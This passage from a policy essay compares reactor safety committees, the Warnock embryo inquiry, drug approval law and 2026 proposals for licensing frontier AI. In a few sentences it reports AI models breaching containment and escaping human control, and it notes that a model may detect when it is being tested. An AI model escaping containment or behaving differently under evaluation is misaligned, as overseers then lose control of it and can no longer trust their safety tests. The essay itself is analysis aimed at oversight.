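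Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, asked for the full letter. The AEC sent it on 13 July with a request to keep it "administratively confidential", and Anderson's staff returned it the same day. The AEC also refused to give a copy to the governor of Michigan, where the company wanted to build. Its officials argued that advisers would be less frank if their opinions became public, and that outsiders would misread a technical document. However, the AEC's head of licensing, Harold Price, had given the applicant company a copy of the safety advice in mid-June.

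On 11 July the company added a programme of experiments to its application. Price's staff accepted that the committee had identified real problems but expected research to solve them before the reactor started. On 1 August three commissioners voted to grant a construction permit and Murray voted against. The fifth was seriously ill. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that the AEC would normally want to be satisfied about safety before construction began, but feared that waiting would delay an important programme. He insisted on calling the permit "conditional", since the company would need a separate licence to operate. The press release did not mention that the vote was split.

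The committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, did not think the AEC had rejected the committee's advice, because the AEC had tied the project to further research. That was a reasonable reading, since the committee had never told the AEC in its letter to refuse a construction permit. But once the company had built an expensive plant, the AEC would find it much harder to refuse permission to run it, a weakness of the conditional permit that Collingridge would have recognised.

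The AEC issued the permit on 4 August. Anderson accused it of "star chamber" proceedings, and Representative Chet Holifield called Strauss "reckless and arrogant". Some of the anger was political, because many Democrats wanted the government to build reactors itself and the House had just defeated a bill requiring it to do so. Three trade unions with members around Detroit and Toledo then petitioned for a hearing. The AEC granted one in October but let the permit stand. It also released the committee's letter and conceded that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

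The unions fought the permit as far as the Supreme Court, which upheld it in 1961. The reactor started in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt. The committee's 1956 letter had not described this cause, but Brooks had come closer in a separate letter that summer, warning that new reactors always bring surprises, many of them in "apparently trivial detail". This was his main argument for building a prototype first.

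### The law of 1957

Anderson had the AEC's licensing investigated and proposed to make the committee's reports public. Commissioner Willard Libby feared that good scientists would refuse to serve if their individual views became known. Most committee members also opposed routine publication but agreed to let Congress see the reports it had requested.

The AEC gave way because Anderson attached the reforms to a bill it wanted, which provided government cover for the cost of a major reactor accident. Companies were reluctant to build reactors without that cover. President Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act on 2 September 1957. The act gave the advisory committee a basis in law, required the committee to review every application for a power or test reactor, and made its reports public. It also required the AEC to hold a hearing on each application.

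Holifield wanted to go further and forbid the AEC from licensing a reactor if the committee reported against it. The House overwhelmingly rejected this amendment, probably rightly. A veto would have made scientists serving part-time decide how much risk the public should bear, a decision Brooks wanted to leave to the commissioners. Under the act as passed, the AEC could still disagree with its advisers, but the public could see when it did.

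### The Warnock Committee

Britain used a different kind of committee to decide what scientists could do with human embryos. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in 1978. In 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and only one research embryologist, Anne McLaren.

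The committee took evidence from professional bodies, religious groups and the public, published its recommendations in July 1984, and dissolved. It did not review individual experiments.

Members of the Warnock Committee could not settle their main disagreement with more evidence. Some believed that an embryo deserved full protection from fertilisation, while others thought that research to treat infertility or prevent disease could justify destroying it. The majority recommended allowing research under licence, up to a time limit. Three members opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos specially for research. The committee printed both dissents in its report.

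Professional bodies had suggested several limits. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed 17 days, when the nervous system starts to develop. The British Medical Association preferred 14. Others, including the Medical Research Council, suggested the end of implantation, the process by which an embryo attaches itself to the womb.

The committee accepted that embryos develop continuously, with no obvious biological stopping point. But it thought that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". It based the limit on the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears about fifteen days after fertilisation and marks where the body will form. Until about then an embryo can still divide into twins, so one could argue that there was not yet a single individual to protect. The committee set the limit at fourteen days, not counting time the embryo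 spent frozen.

Warnock insisted on a limit counted in days. Embryos develop at slightly different speeds, and experts could argue about whether one had reached a given stage or could feel pain. A date in a laboratory record leaves much less to argue about. As Warnock later put it, everyone can count to fourteen. Researchers could also accept the limit easily, because nobody could yet keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for that long.

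The fourteen-day limit could not satisfy people who objected to all embryo research, and Parliament came close to banning such research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of a private member's bill to ban it, but the bill's opponents used up its available time. That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, which applied the limit while the government delayed. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow embryo research.

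The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* limited embryo research by both a biological marker and a fixed day. It prohibited keeping or using an embryo after the primitive streak had appeared, and treated the streak as having appeared no later than fourteen days after egg and sperm were mixed. Researchers therefore had to stop at whichever came first. Breaking the limit was a crime. The act also created a licensing authority whose chair could not be a doctor or an embryo researcher.

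### Experts and lay members

| | Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, from 1957 | Warnock Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Up to 15, chosen for technical knowledge | 16, with one research embryologist |
| Question | Is this reactor safe enough for this site? | What should the law allow? |
| Conflicts of interest | Members could come from industry | McLaren worked for the Medical Research Council, which funded embryo research |
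| Publicity | A report on each application | One report, with signed dissents |
| Force of advice | The AEC had to obtain it but could disagree | None until Parliament acted |

Each committee's membership suited the question it had to answer. Lay members could not have judged whether a hot reactor core would become unstable, while embryologists had no special authority on the moral status of an embryo. The lay majority also made McLaren's possible conflict of interest less important, because she could explain the science but had only one of the sixteen votes on what to do about it.

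The Warnock Committee handled disagreement better than the reactor committee because it published how many of its members dissented and why. The reactor committee's unanimous letter did not distinguish members who were 95% confident from members who were 50% confident, a difference the commissioners needed to know about when deciding what risk to accept.

### The European Union's scientific panel

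The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. According to the Commission, the panel has 60 members serving renewable two-year terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it. Most members are academics, and the others work in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. A separate advisory forum represents companies and campaigners, so the panel does not have to balance their interests.

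The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert. This is a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at European level, or that it meets the act's conditions for systemic risk. An alert can lead the Commission to use its inspection powers or to impose the act's extra duties on the model's provider. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

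1. A majority of the panel, at least 31 members if all 60 posts are filled, must approve the alert.
2. The AI Office has two weeks to process it once it is complete, and can ask for more information first.
3. The AI Office either takes action or closes the alert.

The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a company. At least a third of the members must support the request, and the AI Office must find it necessary and proportionate. Only the member leading the task and the contributors working on it can see what the company provides.

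If the AI Office refuses a request for information, it must give the panel its reasons. The regulation contains no such requirement for closing an alert. It requires publication of the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but does not mention alerts by name. After the Fermi case, this looks like a gap. The AI Office could at least publish a short explanation each time it closes an alert, leaving out trade secrets.

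The regulation protects the panel's independence from companies better than its independence from the Commission. Members cannot be employees of an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish declarations of interest. But the Commission appoints the members and chooses who leads each task, and the AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation provides pay only for tasks the AI Office requests.

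The panel also started late. In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its own enforcement powers began (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, 2025). But it did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026, when only two months of that year remained (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

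The scientific panel's first known contribution to enforcement followed the summer's breaches. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, then suggested questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the questions covered every case in which a model had breached containment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed. On 23 November the members met in person for the first time and discussed which risks to work on, including cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert.

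Suggesting questions is useful because an agency with few specialists may not know what to ask. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. But the answers still come from the companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter complaining that the act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results.

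### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* has a wider audience and no regulatory role. At a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, governments agreed to commission it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also sits on the EU panel, leads the work. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with more than 100 experts contributing. About thirty countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD nominated representatives to an advisory panel, but the writers control the text.

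The International AI Safety Report reviews evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. It does not assess individual companies' applications or recommend particular policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same account of the science. But no agency has to respond to the findings, so a government can praise the report without acting on it.

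The International AI Safety Report added two shorter updates in late 2025 because a yearly report could not keep up with the technology. It also relies largely on published research, while companies keep much of the evidence about their newest models private.

### Finding independent experts

Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that develop them. A rule that excludes all of them leaves regulators to choose from academics, government scientists, former employees and independent evaluators. The EU narrows the choice further by requiring at least four-fifths of its panel to be citizens of the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, while most leading developers are American.

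Members from these groups can still have ties to the companies. Miles Brundage, a member of the EU panel, used to work at OpenAI. Another member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which is now assessing models inside OpenAI. Such people are valuable because they have seen how developers work. The regulation bars certain contracts between a member and a provider but does not specifically address contracts held by a member's employer, so the Commission has to deal with those by requiring declarations of interest and choosing who works on each task. It would be sensible to keep panel members whose organisation assesses OpenAI away from decisions about OpenAI.

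The reactor committee faced a similar shortage. The company behind the Fermi reactor had hired Hans Bethe, a leading physicist of the time, as a consultant. At the June 1956 meeting, Bethe and the company's engineers presented their data, and the committee's members then discussed it in a closed session. An AI panel could use developers' staff in the same way, as witnesses without a vote.

Committee members could compare the company's calculations with results the company did not control. The government owned the experimental breeder in Idaho, and a scientist from the national laboratory that ran it had told the subcommittee what went wrong there. An AI panel lacks this advantage because AI companies run most of the experiments on frontier models themselves. Even a panel with no financial ties to the companies depends largely on what they disclose.

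## Licences and approval before use

Expert advisers on AI can ask a company for evidence, but the company may refuse. A regulator that issues licences is in a stronger position, because the applicant gets no permission until it supplies the evidence. Licences differ in what they cover:

- A licence for a person covers skill and conduct. Steamboat engineers needed one from 1852.
- A licence for a product covers a design or a substance, as with the aircraft licences of 1926.
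- A licence for a site covers a place and what stands on it. Britain's Explosives Act of 1875 required anyone opening a gunpowder factory to submit a plan of the buildings, and to get the consent of the local authority as well as the central government.
- A licence for a stage of development lets a project go as far as the next decision. The Fermi reactor needed one permit for construction and another for operation.

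American medicines law came to control both the product and the stages of its development, but it took almost sixty years to get there.

### From honest labels to safety tests

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned the interstate sale of mislabelled and adulterated drugs. It made sellers declare alcohol, opium, cocaine and several other dangerous ingredients on the label, but it did not require anyone to test a medicine. Officials had to find a bad product after it went on sale and then win a case in court. In 1911 the Supreme Court decided that the ban on false labels covered only a medicine's identity and contents, so a seller could still label a useless mixture as a cancer cure. Congress banned fraudulent claims of benefit the next year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to deceive.

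In 1901, contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed 13 children in St. Louis. From 1902, makers of vaccines and serums in the United States needed a federal licence, while other medicines faced no similar requirement until 1938. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, a study of whether drug regulation would suit AI, regard the 1902 requirement as an early form of gatekeeping.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but did not test whether it was toxic, and no law required such a test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent inspectors to trace the bottles, but could seize them only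 because Massengill had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company that wanted to sell a new drug to send the government an application with the drug's ingredients, manufacturing methods, proposed label and full reports of its safety tests. The application took effect automatically after 60 days unless officials objected or extended the period, to at most 180 days. To refuse an application, officials had to offer the company a hearing and give reasons, such as inadequate tests.

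Approval by default gave companies a date they could plan around. It also meant that a drug could reach the market because a reviewer was too busy to object. Reviewers with doubts had to act before the deadline, but they faced no immediate consequences if they did nothing.

### Thalidomide and proof that a drug works

In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the sedative thalidomide, already popular in Europe, in the United States. The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was poor and told the company that its application was incomplete. The 60-day review period restarted whenever the company resubmitted. Kelsey kept asking for data, first because of reports of nerve damage and then because nobody had shown that the drug was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961 doctors in Germany linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in newborns, and the company withdrew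 its application the following March.

Kelsey's persistence saved many American children, but the law gave her little help. The 1938 act exempted experimental drugs from approval, which let Richardson-Merrell send thalidomide tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors in the meantime for what it called research. Many of the doctors kept poor records of who had taken the tablets.

In October 1962, Congress amended the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to require companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, in addition to showing that it was safe. The law defined this evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. This was the best-known change, although the thalidomide disaster had been about safety rather than effectiveness. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent nearly three years investigating high drug prices and doubtful advertising claims,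 and had a bill ready when the disaster made reform popular.

| | 1906 | 1938 | 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's duty before selling a new drug | Label it truthfully | Submit safety tests | Submit safety tests and controlled trials showing that it works |
| If officials did nothing | The drug stayed on sale | The drug could go on sale after 60 days | The drug stayed off the market |
| Trials on people | No federal approval | Exempt from approval | Company had to submit its plans first and generally obtain patients' consent |

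The FDA's 1963 regulations divided human trials into three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a small number of people, usually healthy volunteers, to look for toxic effects and a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they try it on a limited number of patients with the disease. Phase 3 involves many more patients and usually supplies the main evidence on benefits and less common side effects. A dangerous drug should therefore fail while few people are taking it.

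### How medical research supplied the tests

The FDA could demand controlled trials in 1962 because medical researchers had already learned how to run them. In a British trial published in 1948, the Medical Research Council gave the antibiotic streptomycin and bed rest to 55 tuberculosis patients, and bed rest alone to 52. Researchers assigned patients at random, using sealed envelopes, so that doctors could not choose the healthiest patients for the new drug. After six months, 4 of the patients given streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of those given bed rest alone. If Congress had required "well-controlled" trials in 1906, few doctors would have agreed on what that meant.

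Cancer researchers had worked out the idea of testing in phases. Carpenter and Ezell say that cancer research, especially at the National Cancer Institute, was critical to the FDA's view of phased experiments. The FDA's requirements in turn helped to standardise research, because companies had to produce trials that the agency would accept.

The FDA still had to turn the mandate for "adequate and well-controlled" studies into a workable rule. It issued a definition in 1969, but a federal court struck it down because the agency had not let companies comment first. The 1970 version required a clear objective, comparable groups of patients, steps to reduce bias and a suitable analysis of the results. Companies could now tell in advance what kind of study would count, and outsiders could check a study against the list.

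The FDA needed the definition largely because of drugs already on sale. Between 1938 and 1962 it had cleared thousands of products on safety alone, and the new law applied to them too. In 1966 the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them, and the academy set up 30 expert panels. Manufacturers submitted their evidence, and the panels rated each claim on a scale from effective to ineffective. The FDA then had to act on the ratings, one product or group of products at a time.

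Some companies fought back. Upjohn went to court to keep selling Panalba, a mix of two antibiotics that the panel had judged ineffective in combination, and the drug stayed on the market until 1970. In 1973 the Supreme Court upheld the FDA's definition and let it withdraw a drug without a full hearing if the maker had no evidence that met the standard. By 1984 the agency had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 cases still pending. "Not effective" meant that the maker had failed to prove its claims, so some of those drugs may have helped patients. Twenty-two years was a long wait for an answer, and AI regulators would face a similar backlog if an approval law applied to models already in use.

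### Fewer new drugs after 1962

The best-known criticism of the 1962 law is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 paper, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient not previously sold in the United States. The number introduced each year fell from more than 40 in the decade or so before the law to about 16 afterwards.

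To estimate how many new drugs would have been introduced without the law, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit an equation relating the number of new drugs to earlier demand for medicines. The equation predicted that the number would have stayed close to its old level, so he attributed almost all of the fall to the law.

Peltzman then looked for benefits. If companies had been selling many useless drugs before 1962, doctors would have tried them, been disappointed and stopped prescribing them. New drugs should therefore have held their sales better once the law had the FDA screening out useless ones. Peltzman found little sign of this and concluded that doctors had already been dropping ineffective drugs fairly reliably. He estimated that the law's net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their spending on medicines.

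This is much the same method that Langlois and colleagues used for steamboats, and it has the same weakness. Critics made several points:

- The number of new drugs had started falling before October 1962. Peltzman's averages hide this.
- Introductions also fell in countries that had not copied the American law, which suggests that drug discovery had become harder everywhere.
- A count gives a minor variation on an existing drug the same weight as a cure. FDA officials argued that the number of important new medicines had not fallen much.
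- The academy's panels examined the evidence for each drug directly, and their work led the FDA to reject about 30% of the products it reviewed. That is hard to square with a market that was already weeding out ineffective drugs, although the rejected products may have had small sales.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas addressed the second point in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American decline would otherwise have matched Britain's, stricter American regulation roughly doubled the cost of finding a new drug. This seems a better estimate than Peltzman's, but it probably understates the cost of regulation in general because Britain also tightened its rules after thalidomide. Neither study gives a good estimate of the rare disasters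 that the law may have prevented.

### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions for approval

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must test a product before taking a further step, such as releasing it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Both parts are necessary, so a duty to report test results does not qualify if the regulator cannot act on them, and neither does a licence that anyone can get by filling in a form.

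The two powers reinforce each other. A firm that needs approval has reason to run more tests than it otherwise would, and to run them the way the regulator wants. It also has reason to behave well between applications, because a drug company's future profits depend on products the regulator has not yet approved. Most of the expense comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision.

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell listed six conditions that help this system work for medicines. How well frontier AI meets some of those conditions has changed since then.

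A regulator needs an identifiable product to approve. A drug's active ingredient is the same molecule in every pill, but an AI model is harder to identify because a developer or customer can change what it is able to do by retraining it slightly or connecting it to new tools. Its safeguards can also change. OpenAI had turned off its usual filters before the Hugging Face breach, so an approval that assumed those filters would not have covered the system that caused the damage. A regulator could approve a model together with its safeguards and permitted uses, and require a new application for major changes. It would then have to define "major", much as the Atomic Energy Commission had to define a "large" reactor.

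Licensing requires an identifiable firm, a condition that holds fairly well for now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five. But the company that deploys a model may not be the one that trained it, and may know much less about it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can modify the model, and there may be no firm for the regulator to hold responsible.

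**Measurable risk.** AI fits this condition worst. Drug regulators know many of the ways a medicine can do harm, such as damage to the liver, and how to detect them. They can also use statistics, because thousands of patients take the same drug. If researchers see no cases of some harm among n patients, they can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about

3 ÷ n

A trial of 3,000 patients with no liver failure thus suggests a rate below one in 1,000. An AI developer can run far more tests than that, but if a model passes a million tests without a dangerous action and then handles a billion requests, the same formula allows up to about 3,000 dangerous actions. The formula also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, which is false because testers choose them and a model may detect that it is being tested. Nobody knows what to count when estimating the risk of a catastrophe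 that has never happened.

Drug regulators sometimes approve medicines on the basis of a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that stands in for what patients care about, such as how long they live. This substitution is risky. Results from a large American trial, reported in 1989, showed that two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack more than doubled the death rate. Researchers discovered the mistake because they could count deaths. AI capability evaluations also serve as indirect evidence, but evaluators have no comparable record of outcomes against which to check their tests.

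**Observable testing.** The FDA knows about a drug trial before it begins, and hospitals, outside scientists and statisticians take part. Most tests of AI models happen on the developer's own computers. The embedded assessors who started work at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 have made testing easier to observe, but only at the companies that invited them. Even a strong regulator struggles to oversee testing after it approves a product. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

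**Observable development.** A company cannot easily sell a new medicine in secret, because doctors must prescribe it and insurers must agree to pay. Training a frontier model takes large data centres, which governments could monitor, but a company can use the finished model internally without telling anyone. Rep. Whitesides's office has promoted the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how far AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves. Developers abroad would remain harder to observe.

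Supervision is practical when an industry has a few large companies, and in that respect AI may be easier to regulate than medicines. However, the FDA also relies on doctors, pharmacists and hospitals to control how people use a drug after approval, whereas AI has no licensed profession between the developer and the user.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval of frontier AI may not yet exist, but they do not rule it out. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and lighter rules such as registration and incident reporting could help AI regulators learn. They also acknowledge that a severe accident might happen before regulators had learned much from these rules. In that case, a crude approval system could be worth having even if it sometimes blocked a harmless model.

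### The American proposals of 2026

The White House was long sceptical of such controls. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift in its position to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Before then, Trump administration officials had mostly dismissed the security risks and tried to override state AI laws. In June, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

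The administration went further in October, when it launched a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would give federal review a legal basis, and Senator Maria Cantwell has published a framework for another. None of them is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

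| Proposal | What triggers review | Who tests | Who decides | What can be blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary federal review, June 2026 | A developer agrees to submit a new frontier model | Federal reviewers | The developer | Nothing without the developer's consent |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026, since revised | In the July version, training with more than 10^26 operations, with duties that depend on revenue and spending | Independent verification organisations | Secretary of Commerce | Development or deployment of a dangerous model |
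| Cantwell's framework, October 2026 | Planned release of a model that could cause catastrophic harm | Government and independent experts, with an independent audit before release | Auditors, applying federal standards | Release, until the model passes |
| SAFE AI Act, outlined in November 2026 | Planned use of a model, inside or outside the company | Government evaluators inside the company | Secretary of Commerce | Release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous; rapid growth in capabilities |
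| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Planned release of an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator | Release, until the regulator approves |

As with the drug laws of 1938 and 1962, the most important difference is what happens if the government does nothing. The MONITOR Act would keep an advanced model off the market until the regulator approved it. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration is already doing. That suggests the current voluntary reviews are less voluntary in practice than they sound, but a company could still legally refuse one.

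Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, officials would have to step in to stop a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Its opening words, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, cover both the development and the deployment of frontier AI. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill and noted that the Secretary could suspend either. But Trahan's revised version contains no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have to decide what counts as dangerous without a published threshold.

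The SAFE AI Act would set standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a model. Its sponsors are the Republican Celeste Maloy and the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer. They promise civil penalties and emergency powers over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, not only before its release. CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep people in charge of the research. These controls are closer to the reactor programme's construction permit than to its operating licence.

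Under Cantwell's framework, government and independent experts would test models continually, and a model could be released only after an independent auditor confirmed that it met federal standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists the risks those standards should cover, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and AI agents that escape from test environments. The audit could block a release, but, as with the steamboat inspections of 1838, its strength would depend on who chose and paid the auditor.

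The proposals also differ on state laws. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a nearly 300-page draft published in June that would have overridden many state AI laws for three years. Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal safety framework so far but was harmful overall because of its effect on state laws. The July bill was narrower, overriding new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

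At least one developer, Anthropic, has written its own proposal, a draft bill it had been circulating in Congress before Politico published it in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups had asked Senate leaders to ensure that the government, not the companies, sets binding standards.

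### Objections and replies

Peltzman's argument about delay applies to AI with some force. Developers replace their models within months, so a 180-day review could take up much of a model's commercial life. Customers would go without better tools, including tools for finding and repairing security flaws. These losses are less visible than the harm from a model that the regulator wrongly approved, so officials have reason to be too cautious.

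The usual reply is that staff shortages cause much of the delay. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund FDA reviewers, and review times fell considerably over the following decade. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about AI, arguing that a release gate would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows, so the agency would need enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that, with so few laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

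A deadline would also help, but Congress would have to decide what happens when the agency misses it. Automatic approval, as in 1938, would be dangerous if the agency were understaffed, while automatic refusal would let the agency block a model by ignoring it. As a compromise, Congress could allow limited use after the deadline, such as monitored use by a small group of customers, similar to the phases of a drug trial.

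Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, when the models it was written for would be long out of date. Its emergency powers would start almost at once.

Approval requirements can favour established companies. The process costs a large company a smaller share of its revenue than it costs a small company, and established companies learn how to deal with the regulator. Carpenter and other researchers found in 2010 that later drugs for a disease tended to take longer to get through FDA review than the first ones. Favouritism need not be the reason, since the first treatment for a disease is usually worth more to patients than the fifth.

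The industry group NetChoice complained that the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft of the AI bill could expose entrepreneurs' trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft's penalty of $1 million per violation would matter much more to a new company than to Google.

Supporters answer that small companies would be exempt. Rep. Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act ties its requirements to large spending on AI research, so that smaller innovators can avoid federal red tape. This answer is reasonable for a company building an app, but less so for one trying to become the sixth frontier laboratory, which would face the full requirements just as it began to compete.

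Some critics also expect developers to move to countries with weaker rules. The history of medicines gives limited support to this fear. European countries long had easier approval standards than the United States, but Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe later moved towards the American model. A drug company that wanted American customers had to satisfy the FDA wherever it did its research. The same would hold for AI services sold in the United States, but not for a model that a foreign developer published for anyone to download.

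**Constitutional limits.** The First Amendment makes it very hard for the American government to require permission before publication. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. A developer could argue that publishing a model's weights deserves the same protection.

The government could reply that it is regulating what a model does, not what it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. That argument seems stronger for an AI agent that can break into computers than for the publication of weights, and stronger still for a company selling access to a model on its own servers. Congress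 could also reduce the risk by borrowing safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required a film censor to decide quickly, justify any ban and allow prompt review by a judge.

Vague mandates carry a different legal risk. In 1973 the Supreme Court let the FDA define an adequate and well-controlled trial. Under the Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law merely because the reading is reasonable. If a statute banned "unacceptably dangerous" models without defining the phrase, judges might decide what it meant. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, and an AI approval law would be much safer if it did.

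## Scientists restricting their own research: recombinant DNA

In 1974 a group of American biologists restricted a new kind of experiment by asking colleagues around the world to stop doing it. Unlike drug regulators, they had no statute giving them the power to block anything. Two years later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed rules that grew out of their request. Congress considered writing the rules into law but never did.

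### What the biologists feared

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, besides their main chromosome. Certain enzymes cut a loop open and leave ends that stick to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. When researchers mix opened loops with cut DNA from a frog, some of the loops close again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The researchers then put these loops back into bacteria, which copy the frog DNA whenever they divide. The result is still a bacterium, and the foreign DNA usually amounts to less than one part in a thousand, according to Talbot in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

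In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Several million people had already received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, with no sign of extra cancers, but the data were too limited to show whether the virus caused cancer in people.

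The technique soon became much easier. At a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described joining two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. They worried that a gut bacterium might acquire a gene for a toxin, drug resistance or cancer and pass it on to bacteria that cause disease, though nobody had seen this happen.

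There was also a good reason to expect most altered bacteria to die out, because useless DNA tends to slow their growth. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) gives an example in which altered bacteria start as 90% of a population but grow 10% more slowly than the natural kind. After n generations, the ratio of altered to natural bacteria is roughly

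ratio = 9 × 2^(−0.1n)

This falls to one in a million after about 230 generations, or less than ten days if the bacteria divide every hour. (The NIH's figure was 207 generations.) However, if the new gene helps the bacteria, those carrying it become more common instead. A gene for antibiotic resistance helps them wherever people or farm animals are taking the antibiotic.

### The pause and the Asilomar conference

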